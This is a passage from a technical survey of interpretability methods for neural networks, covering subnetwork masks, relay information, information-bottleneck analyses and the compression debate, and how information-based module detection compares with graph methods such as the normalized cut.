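Subnetwork probing selects part of a network without measuring information. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) introduced it in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* to find out what a language model has learned about grammar. The usual approach is to train a small classifier, or probe, on the model's activations, but the probe may learn the task itself instead of showing what the model had already learned. Cao and colleagues instead used training to choose which parts of the model to remove, and added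 only a simple output layer for the task.

Gradient descent can't adjust a switch that is either on or off, so they use a random gate with a smooth setting θ. The gate's value is

min(1, max(0, 1.2S − 0.1)), where S = sigmoid((log(U/(1 − U)) + θ)/T)

U is a random number between 0 and 1, and T is a constant called the temperature. Stretching S slightly and clipping the result to between 0 and 1 makes values of exactly 0 and 1 possible. With θ = 0 and T = 1, the gate is fully closed one time in 12, fully open one time in 12 and partly open the rest of the time. The penalty is the probability that a gate is not fully closed, averaged over all gates. Training minimizes the task error plus this penalty.

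They tested BERT, a 2018 language model, on labelling parts of speech, finding grammatical relations between words, and finding names. As a control, they repeated the search after resetting the model's layers to random weights, and again after also resetting its *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent words. The table gives the scores in per cent.

| Task | Method | Trained BERT | Random layers | All random |
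|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | mask | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| | probe | 90.3 | 86.5 | 69.2 |
| Relations | mask | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| | probe | 76.7 | 54.1 | 42.8 |
| Names | mask | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |
| | probe | 84.8 | 69.4 | 53.3 |

The masks did better than the probes on the trained model for every task. In the random models, the masks were clearly worse only for names with everything reset. They scored 87.5% for parts of speech with random layers, and most of that performance comes from recognizing individual words, so a high score for a subnetwork means little without a comparison with a random model.

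Even a mask that only keeps or removes each of BERT's 72 large weight matrices, which takes 72 bits to describe, gave good results on parts of speech and relations. These bits describe the selection, not the information that flows through the selected part. Cao and colleagues also masked whole neurons and counted the weights that remained in each layer. The subnetworks for parts of speech were in lower layers than those for relations, and the subnetworks for names were in higher layers than both. In the model with random layers, the remaining weights were spread evenly across layers.

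Csordás and colleagues apply similar masks to individual weights, but theirs are strictly on or off, because a partly open mask could rescale a weight and so change what the network computes. Each weight starts with a 90% chance of being kept, and a penalty lowers that chance unless the task needs the weight. At the end, they keep the weights whose chance is above 50%.

The experiment with two separate sums, described in the first section, showed little reuse of weights. Csordás and colleagues also trained networks to add or multiply two numbers. Both operations used the same input and output units, and an extra input selected the operation. The two operations shared many weights near the input and output and fewer in between. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. A feedforward network with the mask for one operation tended to perform that operation even when the extra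 input selected the other.

The two experiments suggest that networks use different weights for different operations but don't reuse weights when the same operation occurs twice. Whether two operations share weights seems to depend more on whether they share inputs and outputs than on how similar they are. So if we find a functional module that adds numbers, we still don't know whether the network has a separate one elsewhere.

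A mask can also produce an ability that the whole network lacks. Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, trained a small transformer to translate English into Japanese. In training, phrases like "on the table" described only direct objects ("gave the pen on the table to Liam"). They then tested it on sentences where such a phrase described an indirect object ("gave the girl in the room a hat") or a subject ("The friend in the room broke a cup"). They trained masks on half of these new sentences and tested the masks on the other half.

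| Exactly correct translations | Whole network | Subnetwork |
|---|---|---|
| Same patterns as in training | 99.9% | 96.5–99.8% |
| Phrase describes the indirect object | 47.0% | 91.4% |
| Phrase describes the subject | 0.0% | 57.0% |

Kumon and Yanaka take this as a sign that part of the network has an algorithm for the new patterns. But the masks were trained on examples of those patterns, so some of the ability may come from the choice of what to remove. After erasing information about grammatical structure from the activations, the researchers concluded that the subnetwork relied on both grammar and a shortcut that did not depend on it.

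The part selected depends on the relevance variable. Training a mask on correct answers shows that part of the network can do the task, whereas IBCircuit and similar methods train a mask or set of gates to match the network's own output, to find the part that produces its behavior. If a network never translates a pattern correctly, only training on correct answers could find a subnetwork that does.

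### Measuring what passes through a group

All these methods train something in order to select a part. Hintze and Adami (2023), in *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, instead propose a measure that one can compute for any group of units in a hidden layer. The *relay information* of a group is the information that the correct label, the network's answer and the group have in common, given the activations of all the other units in the layer. They write it as

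I_R = H(X_in; X_out; Y_R | Y_0)

where X_in is the label, X_out is the answer, Y_R is the group and Y_0 is the rest of the layer.

The answer depends on the input only through the hidden layer, so in a network without randomness, relay information is the information that the label and the answer still share once the values of the other units are known. Three examples illustrate this, each with a layer of two units. In these examples, a and b are random bits, and the network always answers correctly.

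| Units | Label | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | a and b | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| a and b | a XOR b | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| a and a copy of a | a | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |

In the XOR example, a graph of activations has no edge between the units, but relay information shows that each is essential. In the last row, each unit scores zero because the other already provides all the relevant information. Relay information therefore detects units that are needed together but can miss a unit whose information another unit duplicates.

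Hintze and Adami tested the measure on handwritten digits with a layer of 20 hidden units. These units can form about a million groups, so they used a greedy search. It starts with all 20 units in the group and repeatedly removes the one whose loss reduces the information least, until one remains. This takes 209 calculations. Relay information can also be measured for a single digit, for example to find the units that distinguish a 3 from the other digits.

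To check the method, Hintze and Adami built a network with known modules. They trained ten networks, each with two hidden units and one digit to recognize, then joined them without further training. The search recovered the units responsible for the digits. In a normally trained network, the information about each digit is usually spread over many units. They also performed *knockouts*, a form of ablation, and report that disturbing units with high relay information damaged the functions that the measure predicted.

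When some units duplicate others, the result of the search can depend on which unit it removes first. For example, if three units relay the information and two others duplicate it, the search may keep either set. Following every possible branch would solve this but take much longer, and Hintze and Adami did not try it because they do not expect such duplicates to be common. That may be true of a layer with 20 units, but it seems optimistic for large language models, given their backup attention heads and the six neurons in Llama that can partly replace each other after "an".

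### Training with the bottlenecks in place

To address the problem of unfamiliar noise, Murphy put the bottlenecks in before training. He used a small vision transformer, which cuts a photograph into patches and passes information between them only through its attention heads, and he put a bottleneck after each of the 36 heads. An encoder turns the head's output into a random message with an adjustable average and variance, and a decoder turns the message back into an output. The KL divergence of the message's distribution from a fixed standard one is an upper bound on the information sent. Training minimizes the classification error plus β times the sum of these bounds over all heads and patches.

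With a very high β, the network processes each patch in isolation, while a β of zero puts no penalty on communication between patches. Murphy trained networks with different values of β on photographs in 100 classes. A network without attention classified 69.2% of new photographs correctly, and an ordinary network classified 78.2%. Sending only about one nat for every ten patches raised accuracy by one to two percentage points over no attention, and sending one nat per patch added about two more. Even with β at zero, networks with bottlenecks were up to one percentage point less accurate than an ordinary network.

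Most heads sent nothing when information was expensive:

| β | Active heads (of 36) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 14 |
| 0.01 | 36 |

At β = 10, the single active head is the only channel between patches, so any benefit from combining them must come through it. The head seems to mark patches that belong to a repeated pattern. To test this, Murphy pasted copies of a patch into 4, 16 or 64 other places in the same photograph, and the head's message moved further in the same direction with each increase. Networks trained from two other random starts also developed a similar head.

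This is unusually clear evidence for what one head does, but it comes from a network whose training forced nearly all the other heads to become inactive. Weaker, related signals appeared in one head of the β = 4 network and one head of the β = 1 network. As more heads became active, it became harder to interpret their functions individually. Each value of β also requires training a new network from scratch for 1,000 passes through the data.

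## Can the information inside a trained network be measured?

Noise gates, including those in IBCircuit, give finite results because they add noise. It would be simpler to count the bits that a layer or group of units carries in the unmodified network. Researchers have tried to do this since 2017, mostly to explain why training works so well, but much of what they measured depended on how they rounded the activations.

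### The claim that training compresses

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, treated each layer as a single variable T. They tracked the layer's information about the input, I(X;T), and about the correct label, I(T;Y), during training.

Their network had layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 tanh units. Its task was to sort the 4,096 possible inputs of 12 binary digits into two classes. To measure the information in each layer, the researchers divided the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins, replaced each activation with its bin, and counted how often each combination of bins occurred. They repeated this for 50 random sets of starting weights.

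The layers gained information about the label during a short *fitting phase*, then lost information about the input during a much longer *compression phase*. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which computes each training step from a small random batch of examples. They believed that compression was largely why the networks performed well on new data.

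This would help a search for modules, since a trained layer would contain little besides the information its tasks need. But the two numbers describe whole layers and stay the same under any reversible mixing of a layer's units, so they can't be used to tell which unit does what. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby went further and called the interpretation of single neurons "practically meaningless", because a great many different networks would perform about equally well.

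### Saturation and bins

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the two phases with the original code, then replaced tanh with ReLU. They divided the activations into 100 bins between the smallest and largest values reached during training. The ReLU layers' information about the input rose throughout, with no compression phase.

They explained the difference with a model whose single hidden unit multiplies a normally distributed input by a weight, then applies its activation function. The table gives the binned information about the input, in bits, for a coarse version of this model with four equal bins between −1 and 1 for tanh and as many bins of width 0.5 as needed for ReLU.

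| Weight | tanh | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 3.6 |

With a weight of 0.1, the tanh activations stay close to 0, and the binned values show only their sign. With 0.8, they fill the four bins about equally. With 10, most of them *saturate*, meaning that they lie very close to −1 or 1, and nearly all fall into the two outer bins. A tanh network that starts with small weights and develops large ones will therefore seem to gain information and then lose it, even though the exact tanh activation determines the input in all three rows. ReLU has no upper limit, so a larger weight spreads its positive activations over more bins.

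Saxe and colleagues also tested the other two parts of the theory. Networks compressed about as much when each training step used all the examples as when it used a small batch, so the randomness of small batches was not the main cause of compression. Some networks generalized well without compressing, and others compressed without generalizing well. In one experiment, only some of the inputs were relevant to the task. The hidden layers lost information about the irrelevant inputs during fitting, not in a later phase, even as their total information rose. Measuring only the total can therefore miss a loss of information about part of the input.

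Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied on OpenReview, the website that hosted the paper's peer review. They wrote that Saxe and colleagues "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly" and presented a ReLU network with both phases. Saxe and colleagues tried two more estimators and still didn't find the phases. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen recount this exchange in *Information Bottleneck* (2022) and add that another group later used a new estimator and found both phases in the disputed ReLU case.

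Lorenzen and colleagues also sort 21 studies by their results, drawing on *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020), a review by Bernhard Geiger. Six of the studies found compression, six did not, and nine had mixed results.

### Ten bits in every layer

The estimators disagreed partly because the quantity they were supposed to estimate hardly ever changes. A tanh unit gives a different output for each sum it receives, so its exact output determines that sum. If the sum is a continuous number, specifying it exactly takes infinitely many digits, so I(X;T) is generally infinite in a network with continuous inputs and no randomness.

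On a finite dataset, the information a layer carries about its input is finite but usually constant throughout training. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely inputs, so identifying one takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. If a layer gives each input its own pattern of activations, however similar the patterns, the pattern identifies the input and the layer carries all 10 bits. A tanh layer will almost certainly do this both before training, when its weights are random, and afterwards.

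The same is true of groups of units. A single tanh unit that gives 1,024 different outputs carries 10 bits about the input, and so does every group that contains it. If half the inputs belong to each of two classes, the unit also carries the full 1 bit about the class, even if no later layer could make use of it. A search for the groups with the most information would find almost all of them tied.

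ReLU units can lose information because they output zero for many different inputs. A unit that outputs zero on 512 of the 1,024 inputs and a different number on each of the others carries 5.5 bits. This figure depends more on how often the unit outputs zero than on what it computes. A layer with many such units may still carry all 10 bits needed to identify the input.

Rounding the activations lowers the measured information, but the result then depends on how coarse the rounding is. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the original measurement with different bin sizes. As the bins became smaller, the curves approached a constant 12 bits, the entropy of the 4,096 inputs, and the compression phase disappeared.

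Lorenzen and colleagues avoided this by rounding each activation to one of 256 values during training and passing the rounded value to the next layer, which let them compute the information exactly. They found a fitting phase in every layer and compression in the output layer. Among the hidden layers, only the last one compressed, and only with tanh. Larger networks with many units in each layer were too expressive to lose information even at this precision. So binning alone doesn't explain the compression originally reported, though compression doesn't occur in every network.

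### Labels that leave little to trade off

The bottleneck has another problem if every input has exactly one correct label, as in most image datasets. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, show that each bit the best descriptions keep about the input then provides one bit about the label, until they contain the whole label and further bits add nothing about it. With ten equally common digits, the descriptions contain the whole label at log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits.

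As a result, changing β hardly changes the solution. In the original formula, I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y), any β above 1 selects a description that contains only the label, and any β below 1 selects an empty description. At exactly 1, many descriptions tie, and some are useless. For example, one might contain only whether the digit is below 5, which is 1 bit. Another might contain the digit a random 30% of the time and otherwise be blank, which is also about 1 bit on average.

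Gradually increasing the penalty on information would not reveal the most important parts of a network if the information is measured exactly and the labels are fixed, because the solution would switch abruptly from keeping the whole label to keeping nothing. If the labels are slightly random, the problem is milder but remains. Kolchinsky and colleagues propose a different objective that can reach every point between the two extremes, but it does not rule out the useless descriptions.

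Murphy's vision transformers changed gradually with β, probably because their penalty summed upper bounds for separate heads and patches, and because a small network can't produce the ideal description. The gradual change may therefore be partly due to the design of the bottlenecks.

The result also limits what comparing layers can show. Every hidden layer in an accurate classifier must contain nearly all the information about the label, so the layers can differ substantially only in how much other information they keep.

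### Compression groups inputs, not units

Goldfeld and colleagues made the information finite by adding a little random noise to every hidden unit, both during and after training. The noise is part of the network, so later layers have to work with noisy inputs. In a classifier of handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 hardly affected performance (51 errors on average, compared with 50 without noise), but a standard deviation of 0.5 raised the number of errors to about 2,200.

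Two inputs now count as different only if their activations are far enough apart to be distinguished despite the noise. In some of these networks, the information about the input did fall during training, because inputs of the same class produced more and more similar activations until the noise made them hard to tell apart.

In one of their examples, a single tanh unit receives one of four equally likely inputs. The inputs −3, −1 and 1 belong to one class, and 3 belongs to the other. If the four activations are well separated, the unit carries 2 bits of information about the input. Once training has pushed the first three activations together, there are only two clusters, with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4, and the unit carries 0.81 bits. This equals the entropy of the label, so the unit has lost only information that the task doesn't need.

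Goldfeld and colleagues found the same clustering in networks without noise, and showed that the binned measurements reflected it. Clustering seems the best explanation of the compression that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby saw, since the exact information could not have fallen in their networks. Compression of this kind has limited relevance to modules, because it is a clustering of inputs, and modules are groups of units.

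Suppose a layer of two units has to distinguish four classes, which two bits a and b identify. Each bit is −1 or 1.

| Layer | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Information about the class | Ablating unit 1 damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aligned | a | b | 2 bits | a only |
| rotated | (a + b)/√2 | (a − b)/√2 | 2 bits | a and b |

Both layers compress every class to a single point, and the distances between the four points are the same in both layers. Adding equal noise to both units in each layer would therefore reduce the information equally. But only the aligned layer has a separate unit for each bit. Modules can also exist without compression. The original toy network has two modules, although its hidden units preserve all four inputs exactly.

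### Measurements in 2025 and 2026

Researchers are still trying to fix the theory. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) proposes a new formulation because the original measure of complexity is constant or infinite in networks without noise. But the proof connecting it to the old theory assumes perfect estimates, so it doesn't solve the practical problem of estimation. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) lists two unresolved objections: information is hard to estimate in high dimensions, and compression doesn't reliably accompany good generalization.

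Some newer methods pass a layer's activations through another model before measuring their information. Butakov, Tolmachev and colleagues (2023), in *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression*, compress the activations first. *Energy-Efficient Information Representation in MNIST Classification Using Biologically Inspired Learning* (2026) freezes a trained layer and adds an encoder with random outputs after it. Either approach can make the estimate manageable, but the result depends partly on the added model.

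Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, instead trained 375 networks whose fully connected hidden units output only 0 or 1. In most of their experiments, the measured layers' information about the input ended at least 25% below its peak. In one network trained on handwritten digits, it ended slightly above 3.32 bits, which suggests that most pictures of the same digit produced the same pattern. This fits the clustering explanation. Networks that compressed more weren't consistently more accurate, and the relationship varied with the task, the architecture and the penalty on large weights.

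Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, took similar measurements in language models. Their method has four steps:

1. Scale the list of activations for each token to length 1, so that only its direction matters.
2. Compare it with 100 random directions and divide it among them, giving much more weight to the closest ones.
3. Average these weights over many tokens and calculate the entropy of the result.
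4. Repeat the calculation for tokens that share the same preceding or following text. The drop in entropy estimates the information about that text.

Conklin and colleagues applied this to saved versions of OLMo2, a family of openly available models, from different stages of training. In the models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, information first rose and then slowly fell, as the theory predicts. The model with 1 billion parameters completed the first phase but didn't compress well in the second. Size alone can't explain this, because the pattern was reversed in the older Pythia models. The Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters showed both phases, while the one with 6.9 billion was still gaining information late in training. They think the larger Pythia model was trained on too little data.

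Conklin and colleagues also compared 47 finished models. Models with more information about the following text per bit of information about the preceding text tended to do better on six benchmarks (correlation 0.52). This suggests that the measurement captures something useful, but the 100 directions play no part in how the models work. Dividing activations among these directions is a softer form of binning, so the drop may again reflect clustering. The researchers claim only that the estimates are suitable for comparing models on the same data. They averaged over all the layers of each model and chose not to examine individual heads or circuits, so the results are not evidence for or against modules.

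Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, measured reconstruction accuracy instead of bits. For each convolutional layer, they trained a linear decoder to reconstruct the small patch of input that the layer's filters had read. They measured R², the share of the patch's variance that the decoder recovered on new images. In seven of nine image classifiers, R² fell from about 1 in the first layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last, counting only filters larger than one pixel.

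A layer with few channels can't preserve a complicated patch, so it can have a low R² regardless of training. Spiridonov and colleagues therefore compared each trained layer with a random layer of the same shape. Training's effect on how much of a layer's input the decoder could recover varied across architectures.

### Comparing groups of different sizes

A search for modules has to compare groups of different sizes, such as five units with twenty. Most of these estimates are unsuitable for this because they tend to rise with the number of units, whatever the units do. With 30 bins per unit, the estimate can reach at most log₂ 30 = 4.9 bits for one unit and 9.8 bits for two. Three units could exceed 10 bits, but a dataset of 1,024 inputs limits the estimate to log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits.

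Small samples create an even more misleading effect. Suppose we have 1,000 pictures, half of cats and half of dogs, and some units that switch on and off at random, regardless of the picture. The units carry no information about the animal. The usual estimate, which treats the frequencies in the sample as the true probabilities, would on average give:

| Random units | Possible patterns | Estimated information about the animal |
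|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 0.02 bits |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.63 bits |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1.00 bit |

With 20 units, nearly every picture has its own pattern, so the pattern seems to identify the animal perfectly. Nothnagel and Geiger conclude that about 800 examples are enough for a layer of up to seven binary units, and 10,000 for ten. In larger layers, the estimated information about the input approaches log₂ N, where N is the number of examples. Shuffling the labels and repeating the measurement would reveal the problem, but it still wouldn't distinguish useful units from useless ones, because 20 useful units would also score 1 bit.

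Relay information is similarly hard to measure, even for a small group of units, because it depends on the values of all the other units in the layer. Even if each of the 20 units in Hintze and Adami's hidden layer could only be on or off, the layer would have about a million possible patterns, though far fewer may occur in a trained network.

Adding noise avoids the infinite values, but the result still depends on the number of units. A unit carries 0.5 bits if its signal and noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Four identical copies with independent noise carry 1.16 bits together, because averaging them reduces the noise. This is correct if the noise is part of the network, but it reflects the group's resistance to noise as well as its content. The number of samples needed for a reliable estimate also grows exponentially with the number of units. One plot needed 4 billion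 samples according to Goldfeld and colleagues' formula, but they used 4 million after checking that more made no difference.

Rescaling a unit, which can distort a weight graph, also distorts these measurements. If a ReLU unit's signal has the same variance as the added noise, the unit appears to carry 0.5 bits. Making its activations ten times as large without changing the noise raises the signal's variance to 100 times that of the noise, and the unit then appears to carry 3.33 bits. For this reason, Saxe and colleagues object that information measured with added noise does not provide a common scale for comparing different networks. Noise gates avoid this particular problem by matching the noise to each activation's variance.

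Conklin and colleagues' method corrects for the number of units, d. When d is larger, random directions are all nearly at right angles to a given activation, so the activations would seem more evenly spread. The researchers therefore set a temperature, which controls how strongly the closest directions dominate, to about 1/√(2d ln 100). This gives 0.041 for 64 units and 0.0051 for 4,096. The same correction might work for groups of units within a layer, but they tested it only on whole models.

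For most comparisons, it is probably better to measure how well a decoder can predict the relevance variable from each group. One trains the same kind of decoder on every group, tests it on new examples, and turns its prediction error into a lower bound on the information, as the noise-gate methods do. The 20 random units would then score no better than zero on average, because patterns memorized from the first 1,000 pictures don't help with new ones. The bound has the same meaning for five units as for twenty, but larger groups give the decoder more inputs, so each group must still be compared with random groups of its own size. A decoder that is too simple will also miss some information. For example, a linear decoder would find nothing in two units that carry the label only as a XOR b.

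## Do the two methods find the same modules?

The two methods find the same modules on some graphs. Applied to a random walk on a graph, the information bottleneck tends to find the same groups as the normalized cut. Circuit discovery instead uses the bottleneck to preserve a network's output, and the two methods can then disagree even about a network with clearly separate parts.

### A bottleneck for random walkers

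*An Information-Theoretic Approach to Network Modularity* (Ziv, Middendorf and Wiggins, 2004) uses the bottleneck for community detection. X is the node where a random walker starts, Y is the node it has reached at time t, and Z is the group that contains X. The best grouping keeps as much information as possible about Y, so it puts nodes together when walkers starting from them tend to end up in the same places.

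The choice of t matters because the walker has hardly moved after a very short time, and after a very long time its position no longer depends on where it started. Ziv and colleagues set t to 1 divided by the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the matrix that describes the walk. This is roughly how long it takes for the walker's position to stop depending on which large part of the graph it started in. They put each node in exactly one group and fix the number of groups in advance. One of their two algorithms starts with each node in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger preserves the most information about Y.

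For the two triangles joined by an edge, t is about 4.9 steps. Knowing which triangle the walker started in provides 0.095 bits about its position after t steps. If the groups are AB and CDEF instead, knowing the starting group provides only 0.056 bits. The triangles also have the lower, and therefore better, n-cut, at 0.286 compared with 0.700.

Ziv and colleagues tested the bottleneck method on random graphs of 128 nodes, with four planted groups of 32 and an average of eight edges per node. In one test, two nodes in different groups were 0.3 times as likely to share an edge as two nodes in the same group, so only slightly more than half of a node's edges stayed inside its group. They ran the bottleneck for every possible number of groups and chose the number with the highest Q. This gave the correct number, four, for 82 of 100 graphs. They did the same with *edge-betweenness*, an older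 method that repeatedly removes the edge that lies on the largest number of shortest paths between nodes. It returned between 18 and 89 groups.

The result is only a limited comparison of information with modularity, because Ziv and colleagues used Q to choose the number of groups for both methods and did not compare the bottleneck with a direct search for the highest Q. They were surprised that groups chosen to preserve information also had many internal edges and few external ones, even though the bottleneck never counts edges.

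### From lost information to the normalized cut

Raj and Wiggins (2008), in *An information-theoretic derivation of min-cut based clustering*, explain part of this agreement. They consider a walker that starts at a node with probability proportional to its degree and takes one step per unit of time on average. The derivation has four main steps:

1. Fix the number of groups, K, and put each node in one group. The remaining task is to maximize I(Z;Y), the information that the starting group provides about the walker's position.
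2. Assume that the walker has almost forgotten its starting group. The joint probability p(y,z) is then p(y)p(z)(1 + η), where η is small, and I(Z;Y) is approximately half the average of η², in nats.
3. Rewrite this average as a sum over groups. If S_z is the probability that a walker from group z is in group z at time 2t, then I(Z;Y) ≈ ½(Σ_z S_z − 1). The time doubles because squaring the probabilities amounts to following one walk out and another back.
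4. Assume that t is short. The walker has then left its group with a probability of about 2t × W(z, z̄)/vol(z), the share of the group's edge weight that leads outside, multiplied by the elapsed time.

Putting the last two steps together gives

I(Z;Y) ≈ (K − 1)/2 − t × (n-cut)

The information that the starting group gives about the walker's position therefore falls at a rate approximately equal to the n-cut, so it falls most slowly for the division with the lowest n-cut. If every node is an equally likely starting point and the walk is changed to match, the same argument leads to the *average cut*, which divides by the number of nodes in each group instead of their total degree.

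The derivation needs the walker to have almost forgotten its starting group while t is still short. Raj and Wiggins call graphs where both can hold *fast-mixing*. The two triangles are not a good example, as these values in nats show:

| Average steps | Exact information | After step 3 | Final formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.21 | −0.07 |
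| 4.9 | 0.066 | 0.064 | −0.90 |

The first approximation improves with time, but the second gets worse and soon gives negative values for the information. The best compromise is at about 0.7 steps, where each is off by about 18%. Walkers are slow to leave well-separated groups, so the formula tends to be least accurate for the graphs that are easiest to divide.

The two methods can still choose the same division when the formula is inaccurate, as they do for the triangles. Raj and Wiggins checked this on random graphs of 32 nodes with two planted groups, 500 graphs at each of four levels of separation. They searched separately for the division with the lowest cut and the one with the most information. For the more modular graphs, the two searches agreed with high probability. But both searches started from the planted division, which may have made agreement more likely.

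### Whether layered networks mix fast enough

Neither paper tests the weight graph of a neural network. In such a graph, a walker that steps between adjacent layers always alternates between odd and even layers. Raj and Wiggins avoid this problem by letting the walker step at random times.

Depth also slows mixing, and it is harder to avoid. A network might have six layers, counting input and output, with the same total weight between each pair of neighbouring layers. If the weights within each pair are all equal, the network has no modules. The walker's position still takes about 5.2 steps to stop depending on which end it started from, slightly longer than in the two triangles. With 31 layers, it takes about 183 steps. Ordinary deep networks are therefore unlikely to be fast-mixing. Transformers may mix faster because their graphs have edges that skip layers.

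Sparsity probably matters less, unless it is extreme. A network with 256 neurons per layer that keeps 10% of its weights after pruning has about 26 connections per neuron to each neighbouring layer, so a walker can still reach most of a layer within a few steps. But pruning can leave groups nearly detached, and a walker may take a very long time to leave such a group. If a group is completely detached, the method of Ziv and colleagues doesn't apply, since they consider only connected graphs.

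Slow mixing across layers also affects which groups the methods find. Dividing the six-layer network into its first three and last three layers gives an n-cut of 0.4. Dividing it into left and right halves gives an n-cut of 2ε, where ε is the share of the weight between each pair of adjacent layers that crosses from one half to the other. The left-right division therefore has the lower n-cut only if less than 20% of the weight crosses. Shuffling weights within layers leaves the layers in place, so a shuffled copy can be divided by depth about as well as the original. This may be why Filan and colleagues found no significant structure when they divided their pruned networks into just two groups.

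### Compressing the graph itself

Rosvall and Bergstrom, in *An information-theoretic framework for resolving community structure in complex networks*, compress a graph's edges instead of a walk. Their description of a graph lists each node's group and the number of edges within and between groups. They choose the division whose description matches the fewest graphs, and the number of groups that needs the fewest bits in total, much like the block models described earlier. In the easiest of their tests with one group of 96 nodes and one of 32, this method found two groups in all 100 graphs. Maximizing Q never found two, and returned about five on average. In the hardest version, compression usually found only one group. The method can also group nodes by role. In a well-known graph of friendships in a karate club, it put the five members with the most connections in one group and everyone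 else in the other, unless the researchers required more edges within groups than between them. In a neural network, this could mean grouping neurons by layer.

### What the description has to preserve

The link between the n-cut and the bottleneck depends on choosing the walker's position as the relevance variable. In circuit discovery, all three variables are different:

| | Bottleneck on a graph | Bottleneck in circuit discovery |
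|---|---|---|
| X | the walker's starting node | the activations |
| Z | the group containing that node | the activations after adding noise |
| Y | the walker's later position | the network's output |
| Result | a group for every node | a set of parts to keep |

The derivation by Raj and Wiggins doesn't imply that a cluster of strongly connected neurons is a circuit, because a random walker is a poor model of a signal in a neural network. A walker can move back towards the input, treats positive and negative weights alike, and follows one edge at a time, whereas a neuron adds up all its inputs. Walkers can stay in a group of neurons for a long time even if that group has no effect on the network's output.

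### A network that reads two images

The datasets with two pictures side by side illustrate the difference. Suppose one group of units in a network recognizes the digit in the left picture, another group recognizes the digit in the right picture, and a few later units combine the results to output the sum modulo 10. The digits are independent and equally common, so each carries 3.32 bits.

A graph method may separate the two halves because they exchange few signals. Suppose the six-layer network keeps the halves completely apart in its first three sets of weights and mixes them evenly in the last two. Dividing it into left, right and combining units gives an n-cut of 0.62, compared with 1.17 for dividing it into three pairs of adjacent layers. With only two groups, the division must either put the combining units in with one of the halves or ignore the halves.

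A bottleneck on the output would keep both halves as one circuit. Knowing that the left digit is 3 doesn't help predict the sum modulo 10, because the right digit can still make the sum any value from 0 to 9. Each half alone therefore provides no information about the output, but together they provide all 3.32 bits. If noise replaces the signal from either half, the output is no more accurate than chance.

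The bottleneck needs a separate relevance variable for each image to tell the halves apart. When the left digit is the relevance variable, the left half provides 3.32 bits and the right half provides none, and the reverse holds for the right digit. The network's output can't replace either digit as the relevance variable, because the sum alone contains no information about either one. One solution is to train a decoder to read the left digit from a layer before the halves combine. Another is to hold the right image fixed and vary only the left one. The output then reveals the left digit, and the bottleneck can drop the right half because its activations never change. With this second solution, the combining units belong to the circuits for both digits, which a division into separate groups can't represent.

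Changing the task changes the bottleneck's answer even if the graph still has the same two halves:

| Output | Bits from left half | Bits from right half | Bits from both | Bottleneck on the output keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two independent digits | 0 | 0 | 3.32 | both halves |
| Digit shown in both pictures | 3.32 | 3.32 | 3.32 | either half |
| Left digit only | 3.32 | 0 | 3.32 | the left half |

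In the second case, either half is enough, so the penalty on information favours dropping one of them. Which half the bottleneck drops may depend on small differences between them or on chance in training the gates. A real network makes mistakes, so it may do better with both pictures, and the bottleneck might then keep some of each half.

In the third case, the right half has no effect on the output. Suppose someone trained the network on sums, cut the connections from the right half to the combining units, and retrained those units to output the left digit. The bottleneck would drop the right half, but a weight graph would still contain its strongly connected units. The score would improve, because the right half would have no edges to the rest of the network and so would add nothing to the n-cut.

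Both answers to the third case are valid. The right half is a structural module and may still recognize digits, which would be useful to know before reconnecting it. The bottleneck identifies the units that the current output depends on. For the sum, the graph is more informative about how the network divides the computation, provided that training produced two halves.

*Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks* (Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino, 2018) offers a way to check by describing each cluster with two lists of numbers. The first measures how much the cluster's activations change when the network can't use a given input. The second measures how much each output changes when the network can't use the cluster. In the sum network, a cluster for the left picture should respond only to pixels on the left, and the clusters for the left and right pictures should both affect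 every output. The lists add some of the information about function that a graph leaves out, without requiring a relevance variable before the clustering.

### Evidence from trained networks

No published study seems to have compared the units that graph modularity and an information bottleneck select in the same trained network. Davis, Bhatt and colleagues (2019) come close in *On Network Science and Mutual Information for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, which combines tools from both approaches. They estimated the mutual information between neurons in neighbouring layers, used it as the edge weight, and searched for groups with a high Q. Their main examples were two small networks, one that classifies irises and one that detects forged banknotes.

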